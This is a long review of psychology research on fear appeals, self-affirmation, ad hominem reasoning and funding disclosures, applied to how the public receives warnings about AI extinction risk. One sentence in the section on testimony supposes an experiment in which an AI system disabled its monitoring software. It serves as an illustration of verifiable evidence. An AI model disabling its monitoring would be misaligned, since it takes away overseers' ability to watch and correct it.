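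Peters and colleagues found instead that threat had no benefit when efficacy was low. Their estimate in that condition was negative, though it narrowly missed statistical significance, and they advise against threatening messages unless a pilot study shows that a campaign raises efficacy. Six studies are weak support for a general rule, but theirs is the cleaner test. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages with and without an efficacy statement, but people may already know what to do without being told. Nearly everyone who sees an anti-smoking poster, for example, knows that quitting would help. The average effect of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement therefore doesn't show how people react when they believe there is no remedy.

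Bigsby and Albarracín tried to deal with this by coding messages that cast doubt on the remedy separately from messages that didn't mention it. Fear appeals that described the remedy as ineffective still had a positive effect (0.23), though from only 17 comparisons. Those that described the recommended action as difficult had an effect of 0.09, which was not reliably different from zero. Under a strong version of the model, both effects should have been negative.

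Bigsby and Albarracín also found that telling people the remedy works (response efficacy) helped, but telling them they could manage it (self-efficacy) made no difference (0.29 with such information, 0.31 without). Witte and Allen had found both useful. When Bigsby and Albarracín converted the earlier results to *d*, the effects on intentions were 0.34 for messages with response-efficacy statements and 0.35 for messages with self-efficacy statements. The newer analysis is larger, but the two are hard to separate there as well, because researchers usually include both kinds of information together. Only one of the experiments in Bigsby and Albarracín's follow-up analysis varied them independently.

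None of the three analyses with effect sizes in the table measured opinions of the source as an outcome. Tannenbaum and colleagues list one study that varied the source's credibility. A fear appeal from a highly credible source had an effect of 0.25, compared with 0.06 for one from a source with low credibility. With 134 people in each sample, that difference could easily be chance. The comparison also addresses whether a poor opinion of the source weakens a warning, not whether a frightening warning lowers people's opinion of the source.

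Intentions formed in a laboratory may not last either. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, reports mostly favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and it found that adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

### Frightened people who did not dismiss the warning

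Roberto and colleagues at Arizona State University tested the model during the COVID-19 pandemic, a danger that everyone had heard about. In early April 2020 they surveyed students about the threat, their fear, and the efficacy of social distancing. They also measured two forms of fear control, defensive avoidance and message derogation. A month later they asked how much the students had avoided public places and gatherings. They analyzed responses from the 164 students who answered both surveys.

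The results supported the danger-control half of the model. Students who saw a greater threat were more afraid, those who were more afraid intended to keep their distance, and those who intended to do so mostly did. There was little support for the fear-control half. Witte's model predicts that more frightened students would be more likely to tune out news of the virus, but they were slightly less likely to (a coefficient of −0.15). Fear had no reliable relationship with message derogation (−0.13).

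Higher efficacy went with less avoidance and less message derogation, with a coefficient of −0.05 for each. These are small, but the efficacy score could range from 1 to 25, because the researchers multiplied two five-point ratings. The coefficients appear to be in the scales' original units, since a standardized effect that small would not be significant with 164 people. If so, a student who scored five points higher on efficacy would score about a quarter of a point lower on the five-point derogation scale. This broadly fits the model, although Witte originally said that beliefs about efficacy would be unrelated to defensive reactions.

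Other studies don't consistently support the prediction that fear leads to defensive responses either. Roberto and colleagues cite a review by Lucy Popova, who found seven studies that had tested it. Two supported the prediction, two contradicted it and three gave mixed results.

The COVID-19 study is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, though. The students rated the efficacy of distancing at about 4 out of 5, so few of them can have combined high threat with low efficacy, the condition under which the model predicts fear control. The researchers also didn't test whether the relationship between fear and dismissal was different for students who thought distancing was useless.

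The other difficulty is that the students reported their fear and their dismissal of the news in the same survey. If people dismiss a warning to feel less afraid, as Witte proposed, and it works, they will then report less fear. A survey could therefore find a negative relationship between fear and dismissal. An experimenter can avoid this problem by frightening some participants and not others, then comparing how many in each group dismiss the message.

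Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, randomly assigned 230 people in Mexico and Chile to one of three versions of a Red Cross course on diseases such as cancer and diabetes. One version described only the dangers, and the other two added advice on coping, either before or after the dangers. Which version people received made no significant difference to their defensive reactions or intentions.

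Participants who felt more capable of protecting themselves were less inclined to avoid thinking about the diseases but more inclined to deny the information, for instance by calling it exaggerated. Roberto and colleagues found the opposite for message derogation. The measure of denial was unreliable, which may explain the conflict. Alternatively, people who feel in control of their health may see less reason for alarm, in which case "exaggerated" would be an opinion about the risk and not a defense against fear.

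Dismissing a warning doesn't always stop people from acting on it, perhaps because those who react against it have at least paid attention to it. Moussaoui and colleagues describe a four-country study of cigarette warning labels in which smokers who reacted more strongly against the labels were slightly more likely to try to quit.

### Self-affirmation

Psychologists have tested a way to make people less defensive about threatening messages, based on a theory Claude Steele proposed in the 1980s. Steele suggested that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, so someone who feels secure about one part of life can tolerate bad news about another. In a typical experiment, half the participants spend a few minutes writing about a value that matters to them, such as friendship or religion, while the others write about one that doesn't. Then everyone reads about a risk. In 2000,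 David Sherman, Leif Nelson and Steele used an article linking caffeine to breast disease, and found that women who drank coffee accepted it more readily if they had first written about a value that mattered to them.

The average effects are modest. In 2015 Tracy Epton and colleagues pooled the health experiments and found gains of 0.17 in message acceptance, 0.14 in intentions and 0.32 in behavior.

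The writing exercise addresses threats to identity. It doesn't give people a way to deal with the danger, and it doesn't soften a demand that they agree. It might help with an AI engineer who feels that a warning makes him a villain, but a speaker on the radio can't ask her audience to write an essay first. She could instead say that she admires what engineers have achieved before she says what worries her. This may not work as well as a few minutes of private writing, because the engineer might take the compliment for flattery.

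One result from Tannenbaum and colleagues suggests that identity matters for frightening messages in particular. Some fear appeals ask people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as a tan. When these messages also mentioned death, their average effect across 18 samples was −0.11, the only negative average among the reported categories. The 95% range was −0.41 to 0.18, so the true effect may well be zero or slightly positive. The average was positive across six samples in which the messages did not mention death. Still, a warning that AI could kill everyone has both features when it is addressed to people who are proud of building AI.

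### Warnings about AI

Most of the fear appeals in these experiments ask individuals to protect themselves, for example by getting vaccinated or using a condom. Someone warning about AI usually has no equivalent action to recommend. Listeners can't make themselves safer by giving up chatbots, and the proposed remedies, such as laws and treaties, depend on governments and companies. An honest warner may also have to admit that nobody knows whether those remedies would work. On Witte's account, people who believe the warning would then perceive a large threat and little efficacy, the combination most likely to lead to fear control.

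Witte discussed comparable dangers, drawing on work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that people judge hazards partly by how much they dread them and partly by how unfamiliar they are. She thought hazards high on both, including nuclear accidents and DNA technology, would combine high threat with low efficacy. People who live beside a reactor might therefore deny that an accident could happen, ignore the reactor, or protest angrily, and she counted all three as fear control.

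Protest is an odd item on that list, because a protest that closes the reactor removes the danger. For people who can't afford to move, it may be the only form of danger control available. Likewise, someone who marches outside an AI company's offices may be venting his fear, trying to change policy, or both. A model built around what individuals do for their own health doesn't offer a good way to distinguish these motives, so researchers who use it to study AI warnings would have to ask people whether they thought the protest could work.

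An older survey gives some idea of what people want to know about a danger. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll of people living near two French nuclear sites, in which only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public, and 43% wanted information about accident prevention and the consequences of exposure to radioactivity. Warnings about AI that describe the catastrophe at length and only briefly mention a remedy, such as a treaty, may therefore give too little space to what people want to know.

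The meta-analyses also include a few messages about shared dangers. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, fear appeals about the environment had the weakest effect of any topic, at 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect, 0.24, for messages about the environment and society. They counted changes in attitude, which Bigsby and Albarracín left out, and people may change their attitudes more readily than they act. The 0.06 and 0.24 estimates each rest on little more than ten samples. They are a reason to expect a frightening message about AI to have less effect than one about smoking, but a weak effect doesn't show that people attacked the messenger.

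*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of opinions before and after a real warning, a talk at Harvard University in March 2026 on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

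Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. While 61% of people didn't change their answer, 29 people raised their estimate and six lowered it. The biggest shift was among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it.

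So a talk about human extinction did not drive this audience into denial. But people who think Soares is a crank had little reason to attend. Before the talk, 93% of the respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their median estimate of 50% was ten times the figure that AI researchers gave to a similar question that year. An audience like this could be almost immune to the reactions that Witte describes, and the survey could not detect that.

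Some of the rise may also reflect people giving the answers they thought the organizers wanted, which is a bigger concern when the speaker is one of the researchers. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and some of them might have left because the talk annoyed them. Above all, nobody asked the audience how frightened they were or whether they trusted Soares, so the results can't show whether anyone who rejected the warning did so by discrediting him.

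A better test would recruit people at random, without telling them the subject in advance. Everyone would watch the same scientist warn about AI, but the warning would vary. She would describe either a mild danger or a catastrophe, either explain a remedy and the evidence that it works or offer no remedy, and either insist that viewers agree or invite them to decide for themselves. Viewers would report their fear immediately afterward, then list their thoughts, and finally rate her competence, honesty and independence. Coders would separately count the listed thoughts about exaggeration, manipulation and the scientist herself.

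Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose catastrophic warnings raise hostility toward the scientist by 0.3 standard deviations when she offers no remedy, and not at all when she offers one. Researchers would need about 1,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That sample would also be large enough to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of people who attack her in their written thoughts.

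A second warning a week later would show whether people had rejected the scientist or only her message. Half the participants would hear it from her and half from a stranger with the same qualifications. If the people she had frightened dismissed both speakers equally, they would probably be defending themselves against the subject. If they dismissed only her, they would be derogating the source.

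## When a messenger's interests are a reason for doubt

A listener who dismisses the radio scientist because of her donors may be protecting himself from an unpleasant idea, but he may also have a good reason to trust her less. Whether he does depends on an argument that people seldom state in full:

1. The scientist has an interest in people believing that AI is dangerous.
2. Because of that interest, she would say it was dangerous whether or not it was.
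3. So her saying it is weak evidence.
4. So AI is not dangerous.

The last step does not follow. If her word is no evidence either way, it should leave the listener's view of AI risk unchanged. He needs other evidence to conclude that AI is safe. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) lists questions to ask about such arguments, including whether the critic concludes only that the speaker's credibility is in doubt or that what she says is false. In one of Walton's examples, a child rejects a warning against smoking because the parent who gives it smokes. The child can fairly question the parent's sincerity, but the parent's habit doesn't make cigarettes any safer.

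In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the philosopher David Hitchcock thinks that people who allege bias rarely mean that the biased person's claims should be rejected. He describes a 2005 talk in which a climate scientist said that people with much to lose were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. When somebody asked what the audience should conclude, the scientist answered that the critics were not motivated by "a scientific interest in the truth". Hitchcock later suggested to him that he had only been warning the audience to examine such criticism carefully, and he agreed, but his answer at the talk was much stronger than that. Listeners who have to draw their own conclusion may go even further.

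The earlier steps can also fail. Showing that a source has an interest is usually easy, but few sources have only one. The scientist depends on donors, but she may also want the respect of colleagues who would notice if she exaggerated, and she might earn more at an AI company. The listener needs to know which way these interests push her on balance.

It is much harder to show that she would give the same warning even if it were false. People often acquire an interest because of what they already believe. If the scientist became worried and then gave up a professorship to found her institute, she was worried before she had donors, and her decision to leave was some evidence that she had found something worrying. Her later warnings are weaker evidence, because she might have to close the institute if she changed her mind. The best guide is her record, such as whether she has ever withdrawn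 a warning or published a result that disappointed her donors.

### A worked example

A source that sometimes gives false warnings can still provide useful evidence, depending on how much more often it warns when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener puts the chance of a serious risk from AI at 20%, and that an expert with no stake in the matter would warn 60% of the time if the risk were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. In 100 such situations, the risk would be real in 20, and the expert would warn in 12 of those and in 12 of the other 80. Half of her warnings would be true, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate to 50%.

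An expert who gains from alarm might warn 80% of the time when a risk is real and 60% of the time when it isn't. If 20 out of 100 risks are real, she gives 16 true warnings and 48 false ones, so a warning from her raises the estimated probability that a risk is real only from 20% to 25%.

A critic who convinces the listener that the first expert is really like the second therefore lowers the listener's estimate from 50% to 25%. That is a large drop, but 25% is still slightly above where he started. If the listener thinks the accusation has an even chance of being right, his estimate should be about 32%.

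The same reasoning applies to skeptics. Suppose an engineer with no stake would publicly dismiss the risk with probability 0.6 if the risk were not real and 0.15 if it were. His dismissal lowers a listener's estimate that the risk is real from 20% to about 6%. If he owns shares in an AI company and those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, his dismissal lowers the estimate only to about 16%. Learning about his shares therefore brings the listener most of the way back to 20%, but gives the listener no reason to go higher.

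The table adds two other kinds of source and shows what the listener should think if either kind had the chance to warn but said nothing.

| Source | Warns if risk is real | Warns if it isn't | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 60% | 15% | 50% | 11% |
| Gains from alarm | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| Gains from alarm and almost never misses a real danger | 98% | 60% | 29% | 1% |
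| Loses by warning | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |

A warning is weak evidence of danger when it comes from an organization that gains from alarm and rarely misses a real danger. If such an organization, for example an institute that depends on donations from frightened people, investigates a widely feared danger and reports nothing, the danger is probably small. A warning from someone who loses by giving it, such as an employee who holds shares in the company he is warning about, deserves more weight than one from a neutral expert.

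Hearing from an interested source should sometimes leave the listener below 20%. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) gives a Bayesian account of how a weak argument in favor of something can lower belief in it, because the audience infers that the speaker had nothing better to offer. An institute with plenty of money and every reason to find the best evidence of danger gives its audience grounds for doubt if all it produces is a vague analogy. But this doubt comes from the weakness of the case, which a critic can discover only by reading it.

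### Experiments on discounting a source

Psychologists have used the same kind of calculation to study how people respond to personal attacks. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, use a model in which a source is either reliable or unreliable, and an unreliable source is as likely to assert a claim as to deny it, whatever the truth. If *C* is the claim, *a* is the source's report that it is true and *R* means that the source is reliable, then the probability of hearing the report if the claim is true is

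P(*a* | *C*) = P(*a* | *C*, *R*) × P(*R*) + 0.5 × (1 − P(*R*))

The formula for a false claim is the same, with "not *C*" in place of *C*. Bayes' theorem then combines the two results with the listener's initial belief.

Oaksford and Hahn assume that people start by trusting a speaker almost completely. Someone who has no idea whether to invest in a company starts at 50% confidence and rises to 99.5% when a person who seems reliable recommends it. If he learns that this person is only 50% likely to be reliable, his confidence falls to 75%. Attacking the source does much less damage to a claim that the listener already had reason to believe. A patient who is 80% sure that she should give up smoking rises to 99.9% on her doctor's advice, and falls only to 92% when she learns that the doctor smokes.

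With a starting belief of 20%, the same model gives a fall from 98% to 43%. Attacking the source should therefore be especially damaging to warnings that sound improbable, as warnings of human extinction do to many people. But few listeners would have trusted a stranger on the radio almost completely, so the actual fall would usually be smaller.

In their experiment, 32 psychology students read short dialogues in which one character attacked an absent third person and another character had to decide what to believe. On average, the students thought that belief in the third person's claim should fall from 0.50 before the attack to 0.37 after it. In one dialogue, a woman had recommended a contractor owned by her father-in-law, and the attacker said that her recommendation was therefore certainly bad. When the other character had initially thought the recommendation was highly likely to be good,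 the students thought his confidence should fall from 0.68 to 0.51. So they treated the family tie as a reason for doubt, but not as proof that the advice was wrong.

The model explained 96% of the variation in the average ratings, but the researchers had chosen its starting beliefs by hand to fit only eight averages. In 2012 Adam Harris, Anne Hsu and Jens Koed Madsen had run a stricter test with arguments that a policy was bad because Hitler had supported it. They derived their predictions from probabilities that participants had stated themselves, and the predictions matched the ratings well. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, also found people very sensitive to whether a fact about a source is relevant to its claim. They doubt that jurors can disregard a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to.

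This model assumes that an unreliable source makes random errors, but a source with an interest errs in a predictable direction. The model therefore doesn't account for how a biased source's warning and its silence differ as evidence.

### Testimony and arguments that anyone can check

In Oaksford and Hahn's model, how reliable a listener thinks a source is limits how far its claims can move him. If he is 50% confident in a claim and thinks the source is 60% likely to be reliable, its report can't raise his confidence above 80%, however conclusive the evidence it says it has. But this limit applies only if he has no evidence besides the source's word.

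If the scientist says that she has studied AI for twenty years and is frightened, she is giving testimony, and her honesty and independence matter a great deal. If she publishes an experiment in which an AI system disabled its monitoring software, and includes the code, other people can rerun the experiment, and her donors can't influence their results. Aikin (2025) makes the same point about reasoning in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*: people give arguments so that their audience doesn't have to take their word, and a valid argument remains valid whoever gives it.

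Aikin still thinks that character can matter after someone has given an argument. Complicated reasoning can hide a mistake, so an audience that can't follow every step relies partly on the author's honesty. A speaker can also leave out evidence. The scientist might have run her experiment fifty times and published only the one run in which the system misbehaved, and the published code would still work. Finally, someone who won't suffer if a policy fails may accept a weaker case for it than the people who will.

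These are reasons to look harder at the argument, and a critic can use the accusation to decide what to check. Somebody who suspects that donors influenced the experiment should ask how many times it was run.

Most people can't rerun an experiment on an AI system, so they have to take even a published result partly on trust. They can still ask whether someone who would gain from finding a mistake has looked for one. If engineers at the company that built the system have examined the scientist's code and dispute only her interpretation, a listener can be fairly confident in the result itself without trusting her or the engineers very much.

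### Many voices and one funder

Agreement among experts is strong evidence if they reached their conclusions separately. With the same numbers as before, independent warnings from three experts with no stake should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 94%.

Now suppose that one foundation pays all three. The listener thinks there is an even chance that its money has made all of them the kind of expert who gains from alarm, and otherwise it has affected none of them. The three warnings should then bring him only to 45%, which is less than a single warning from an expert he knew to be disinterested. If each expert had a different funder, each with an independent even chance of having this effect, the same three warnings would bring him to 62%. All three experts are then less likely to be compromised, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

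*The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) gives the example of three economists who all predict a crash and turn out to work for the same company. In an experiment reported in *Reasoning about dissent* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2019), 100 people heard two economists predict a stock market crash and a third deny it. The participants then learned that all three economists had attended the same school and held the same economic theories. Belief in a crash fell if the school had a poor reputation, but rose if it had an excellent one. A shared background can evidently count in experts' favor, and a shared funder could too, if it was known for supporting people who had proved it wrong.

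The same experiment shows how a message affects trust in its source. Participants considered the first economist less reliable after he predicted a crash, which most of them thought unlikely, and more reliable after a second economist agreed with him. It is reasonable to trust someone a little less for saying something improbable. But using that lower trust as another reason to reject the same prediction is a mistake, because it counts the prediction's improbability twice.

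A funder can also produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. If a foundation supports only researchers who already think AI is dangerous, each of them may be sincere and competent, but the number who warn reflects the foundation's budget and is weak evidence of how many experts are worried. The same is true of a company that hires only researchers who think its products are safe.

Experts can have connections that don't involve money. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish between sources that share a background, sources that have conferred and sources that rely on the same evidence. People seem to make reasonable allowance for shared backgrounds but often overlook shared evidence. A listener might therefore readily notice that two institutes have the same donor but miss that five unconnected institutes all cite the same survey.

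### Accusing the accuser

The scientist might answer the remark about her donors by saying that her critic attacks her because he can't face her warning. She may be right, but she is now explaining his opinion by his motives, and if she uses that to dismiss his doubts, she is derogating a source too. He can reply that it is convenient for her to treat every critic as frightened, and they can trade such accusations indefinitely without discussing AI.

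Psychological terms such as "denial" make such a diagnosis sound scientific, but in the COVID-19 survey, more frightened students were no more likely to call the news exaggerated. The diagnosis also uses the same reasoning as the argument about donors: the critic has an interest in not being afraid and would dismiss the warning whether or not it was true, so his dismissal is weak evidence. At most, this justifies giving his opinion no weight. If he has said that operators could simply cut the power, the person defending the warning still has to explain why they might be unable to.

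People find this pattern hard to see in themselves. Aikin points out that anyone who uses an argument thinks it supports the conclusion, so people see their own attacks as fair questions about credibility and only other people's as fallacies. He also describes the temptation to infer from an opponent's insults that he would have used a better argument if he had one, so his case must be weak and one's own must be strong. This resembles the reasoning about faint praise but is less secure, because someone with a good argument may still choose the insult.

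Aikin recommends avoiding personal arguments when other evidence is available, because people tend to overrate attacks on opponents and underrate attacks on their own side. That is good advice for two researchers who can both judge the data. But a listener who can't judge it has to decide whom to trust, and a source's interests may be among the few useful facts he has.

### Tests for warners and skeptics

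The following questions apply equally to an institute that depends on worried donors and to an engineer whose shares would lose value if governments restricted AI.

- What is the evidence for the interest, and does the source have other interests that push the opposite way?
- What would this source have said if the truth were different? A record of statements that cost it money or allies is a good sign.
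- Would you give the same weight to an equally large interest on the side you agree with?
- Are you relying on the source's word, or can somebody check the claim? If somebody can, find out who has tried and what the source might have left out.
- How many separate voices remain once you group together those with the same funder, employer or evidence?
- After discounting the source, are you back near the opinion you held before it spoke? If you have gone past that point, you need a reason that has nothing to do with the source's motives.

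## What accusations and funding disclosures do to belief

Telling people that a scientist has a financial interest can lower their belief in her claim about as much as pointing out a flaw in her research. This result comes from experiments that presented the accusation as established fact to people who knew nothing about the topic. Accusations from strangers online seem to lower belief less. Doctors discount industry-funded research in some studies but not in others. None of these experiments concerned AI.

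### Six attacks on a scientist

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, showed people short scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. Nine claims were about medicine or biology and three about energy or climate. All were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have a firm opinion. One was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Half of the claims that each participant read stood alone, and the others came with one extra sentence of criticism. For the foot powder, the sentence was one of these:

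- The study had no control group.
- An ethics committee had found that the researcher fabricated data in this study.
- The committee had found that he fabricated data in an earlier paper.
- He had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for more than eight years.
- His degree came from a university with very low standards.
- Many researchers in his field considered him sloppy.

Participants then rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", with instructions to judge the claim's truth rather than the researcher. The first experiment had 439 students and the second 199 American adults. The table shows the average drop in support compared with the same claims without criticism.

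| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Flaw in the evidence | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Sloppy reputation | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Degree from a poor university | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The two attacks on competence had no reliable effect. The other four lowered belief, and they did not differ reliably from one another in either experiment. One of the claims averaged 3.03 when presented alone, so a drop of 0.6 would move it from mild support to just past the middle of the scale.

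A consulting job did as much damage as fraud, which is odd because fabricated data make a study worthless, while a consultant's study may be sound. Barnes and colleagues had expected fraud in the study itself to do the most harm. They suggest that one serious attack removes most of people's trust and leaves little for a second to remove. The design may also be responsible. Participants had only one sentence of support for each claim, so any serious doubt about the source would leave them with almost no reason to believe the claim.

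The result for competence may depend on the wording, since an ethics committee's finding and eight years of payments are specific facts, while "sloppy" is only some colleagues' opinion. But insults to a professor's intelligence also had no reliable effect in Cameron and colleagues' experiment. A critic of the radio scientist would probably do more damage by mentioning her donors than by mocking her degree.

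### Accusations from strangers

Barnes and colleagues presented the accusations as facts, and nobody answered them. On social media, an accusation is usually one person's opinion. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Attacking science on social media*, showed screenshots of Facebook posts to 144 people, mostly German students. Each post reported a scientific finding about homeopathy, genetically modified food, crime by refugees or childhood vaccination. The top comment dismissed the study for one of four reasons: the researchers were incompetent, they had a conflict of interest, their methods were unsuitable, or the subject was too complex. Under the homeopathy post, for example, the conflict-of-interest comment said that many of the researchers received grants from the pharmaceutical industry. A second study with 160 people was almost the same, but the commenters appeared to be scientists.

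In both studies, people rated the researchers' integrity lowest after a comment about motives. The differences were modest, and the only reliable ones were with the incompetence comment in the first study and the methods comment in the second. Neither ratings of the researchers' expertise nor agreement with the finding depended on the type of comment. People's existing attitudes to the topic predicted their answers better than the comments did.

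The comments may still have lowered agreement with the finding. Every participant saw a hostile comment under every post, so all four types might have lowered it equally. But the motive attack had no special effect on agreement, although it had some on trust in the researchers. Gierth and Bromme suggest that readers gave little weight to a vague remark from a stranger. When the commenters were scientists, the type of comment did affect how credible people found the claim. The most damaging comment was that the subject was too complex, which isn't an attack on anyone's motives.

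People agreed more with attacks on motives when the topic was homeopathy or vaccination than when it was modified food or refugee crime. Gierth and Bromme think this is because the German public had heard a lot about the pharmaceutical industry's influence. If so, people who already distrust technology companies may readily believe that a company scientist is protecting profits. They may be slower to believe that a small institute gains from alarm, because they have never thought about who funds it.

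Some people reject scientific work because they have a low opinion of the scientist. *Contested science communication*, an analysis of newspaper articles and the comments below them, describes readers who portray a scientist negatively and give that as their reason for rejecting the work. We can't tell from the comments how many other readers they persuaded.

### Doctors and industry funding

Funding disclosures are less hostile than accusations, because they state who paid and leave readers to decide whether it matters. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) tested such disclosures on American internists. The researchers invented three drugs, for angina, diabetes and unhealthy cholesterol levels, and wrote summaries of trials with strong, middling or weak methods. Each summary either mentioned no funder, named the National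 Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency, or named a drug company with which the lead author had financial ties. Of the 503 physicians sampled, 53% responded, and each read three summaries.

The physicians could tell good methods from bad ones and were more willing to prescribe drugs that had done well in rigorous trials. But they discounted company-funded trials whatever the methods. According to results quoted by Science-Based Medicine, a blog that defends evidence-based treatment, naming a company as the funder, compared with naming no funder, multiplied the odds that physicians would have confidence in a trial's results by 0.71 and the odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug by 0.68. If half of them would have been confident with no funder named, about 42% would be confident with a company named. NIH funding inspired the most confidence, according to NEJM Clinician,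 a publication for doctors.

The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law center at Harvard, noted that the discount applied even to large, well-designed trials, which worried Kesselheim and colleagues. They believed a trial's methods should count for more than its funding. The surgeon David Gorski, who wrote the blog post, mostly agrees but points out that selective reporting can spoil even the best-designed trial. There is some reason for suspicion, since a review cited in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning trials, found that industry-funded studies reach favorable conclusions about a third more often than others.

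Two European experiments found no clear effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) had 395 Dutch psychiatrists evaluate a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. On a ten-point scale, its credibility averaged 4.64 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The psychiatrists largely agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results, with an average agreement of 8.0 out of 10, but those who worried most about company influence were no more likely than the rest to doubt the company-funded trial.

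In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues gave each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real, company-funded trials. Disclosing the funder alone made no reliable difference to the doctors' confidence in the conclusions. When the summary also disclosed the authors' financial ties, confidence was 0.4 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 points lower to 0.4 points higher.

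These studies conflict less than they seem to. By a standard conversion, the American odds ratio for confidence equals a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and both European results are compatible with a drop as small as the American one. The American physicians also read three summaries with different disclosures, so they were more likely to notice the funding than Europeans who read one summary with the funder named at the end. A routine disclosure probably has a small effect on doctors, who may overlook it. A speaker who volunteers the same fact to disarm critics may get a different reaction.

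### Adding a nonprofit or a university

*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an organization that needs industry money can reassure the public by including respectable partners. The participants were American adults recruited online. In the first experiment, 526 people read about a proposed study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. The partners were some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit advocacy group. In the second, 627 people read about a similar partnership to study possible health benefits of genetically modified grains.

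Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fairly they expected the partners to conduct the research, including whether the partners would use the best evidence or hide unwelcome findings. The table gives the average for some of the combinations, each rated by 26 to 50 people.

| Partners | Trans fats | Modified grains |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and the nonprofit | 4.18 | 4.01 |
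| Kellogg's and Purdue | 4.23 | 4.20 |
| Kellogg's, Purdue and the nonprofit | 4.82 | 4.58 |
| All four | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| Purdue and the nonprofit, without Kellogg's | 5.48 | 5.32 |

Across all the combinations, including Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including the nonprofit raised it by 0.41 and 0.27, offsetting less than half of the loss. Including the university raised it by about 0.2 points each time, which could be chance, and including the government agency made no difference. Leaving out Kellogg's would therefore have improved perceived fairness more than adding the other partners did.

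In a third experiment, Besley and colleagues asked people to explain their opinions. Of those asked about a partnership that included Kellogg's, 69% called the company a problem, often because it had a stake in the results. Thirty percent said the other partners might keep the company in check, though some of these people only hoped so.

The fairness scale probably exaggerates the company's effect a little, because one item asked whether the partners would "slant their research to favor industry needs", and its ratings almost had to get worse once a company joined. Besley and colleagues also asked whether people would follow the results in their own diet, share them, and want the government to pay attention to them. Including Kellogg's lowered the combined score on these questions by 0.68 and 0.53 points, about three quarters of its effect on fairness.

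### Feeling manipulated and feeling vulnerable

People can suspect that a source wants to influence them and still be influenced. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (2002) examined what else people need in order to resist. They taught students to tell whether an advertisement cited a real expert or somebody who only looked like one, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. Afterward, the students found advertisements with fake experts less persuasive and those with real experts more persuasive. In a second experiment, the effects of the training lasted, extended to new advertisements, and held outside the laboratory.

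In their third experiment, Sagarin and colleagues tried to make students feel that they could be fooled. The students who resisted most had just learned that an advertisement with a fake expert had fooled them. The researchers concluded that people resist when they both see an undue intent to manipulate and believe they are personally vulnerable to it. Many people think that advertising works on others but not on them, so they see no need to defend themselves.

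This might explain the Dutch psychiatrists, who agreed that companies influence research but may have thought they could judge a trial fairly anyway. It also suggests why an accusation of manipulation may not be enough to turn listeners against a source. They may agree that the radio scientist is trying to frighten people but feel confident that they can judge her argument themselves. Trying to persuade people is also different from manipulating them. *Controversy matters*, a study of scientists who advocate policies, describes an earlier experiment in which people thought a climate scientist wanted to persuade them even when he only reported findings, and more so when he also argued for a solution.

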